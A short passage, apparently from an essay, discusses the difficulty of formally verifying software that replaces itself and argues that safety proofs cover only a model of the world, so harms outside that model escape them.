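Software that replaces itself is harder to verify. If each version must prove that its successor's proofs can be trusted, the known method assumes another inaccessible cardinal for each generation. Stronger axioms might have a practical use here, and whoever sets the requirement would have to decide in advance which ones to accept.

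The more serious objection is that a safety proof is about a model of the world, and the system may cause harm in ways the model leaves out. This is a much harder form of Buzzard's first question, because nobody has a definition of harm comparable to the textbook definition of the zeta function, which mathematicians have agreed on for generations.
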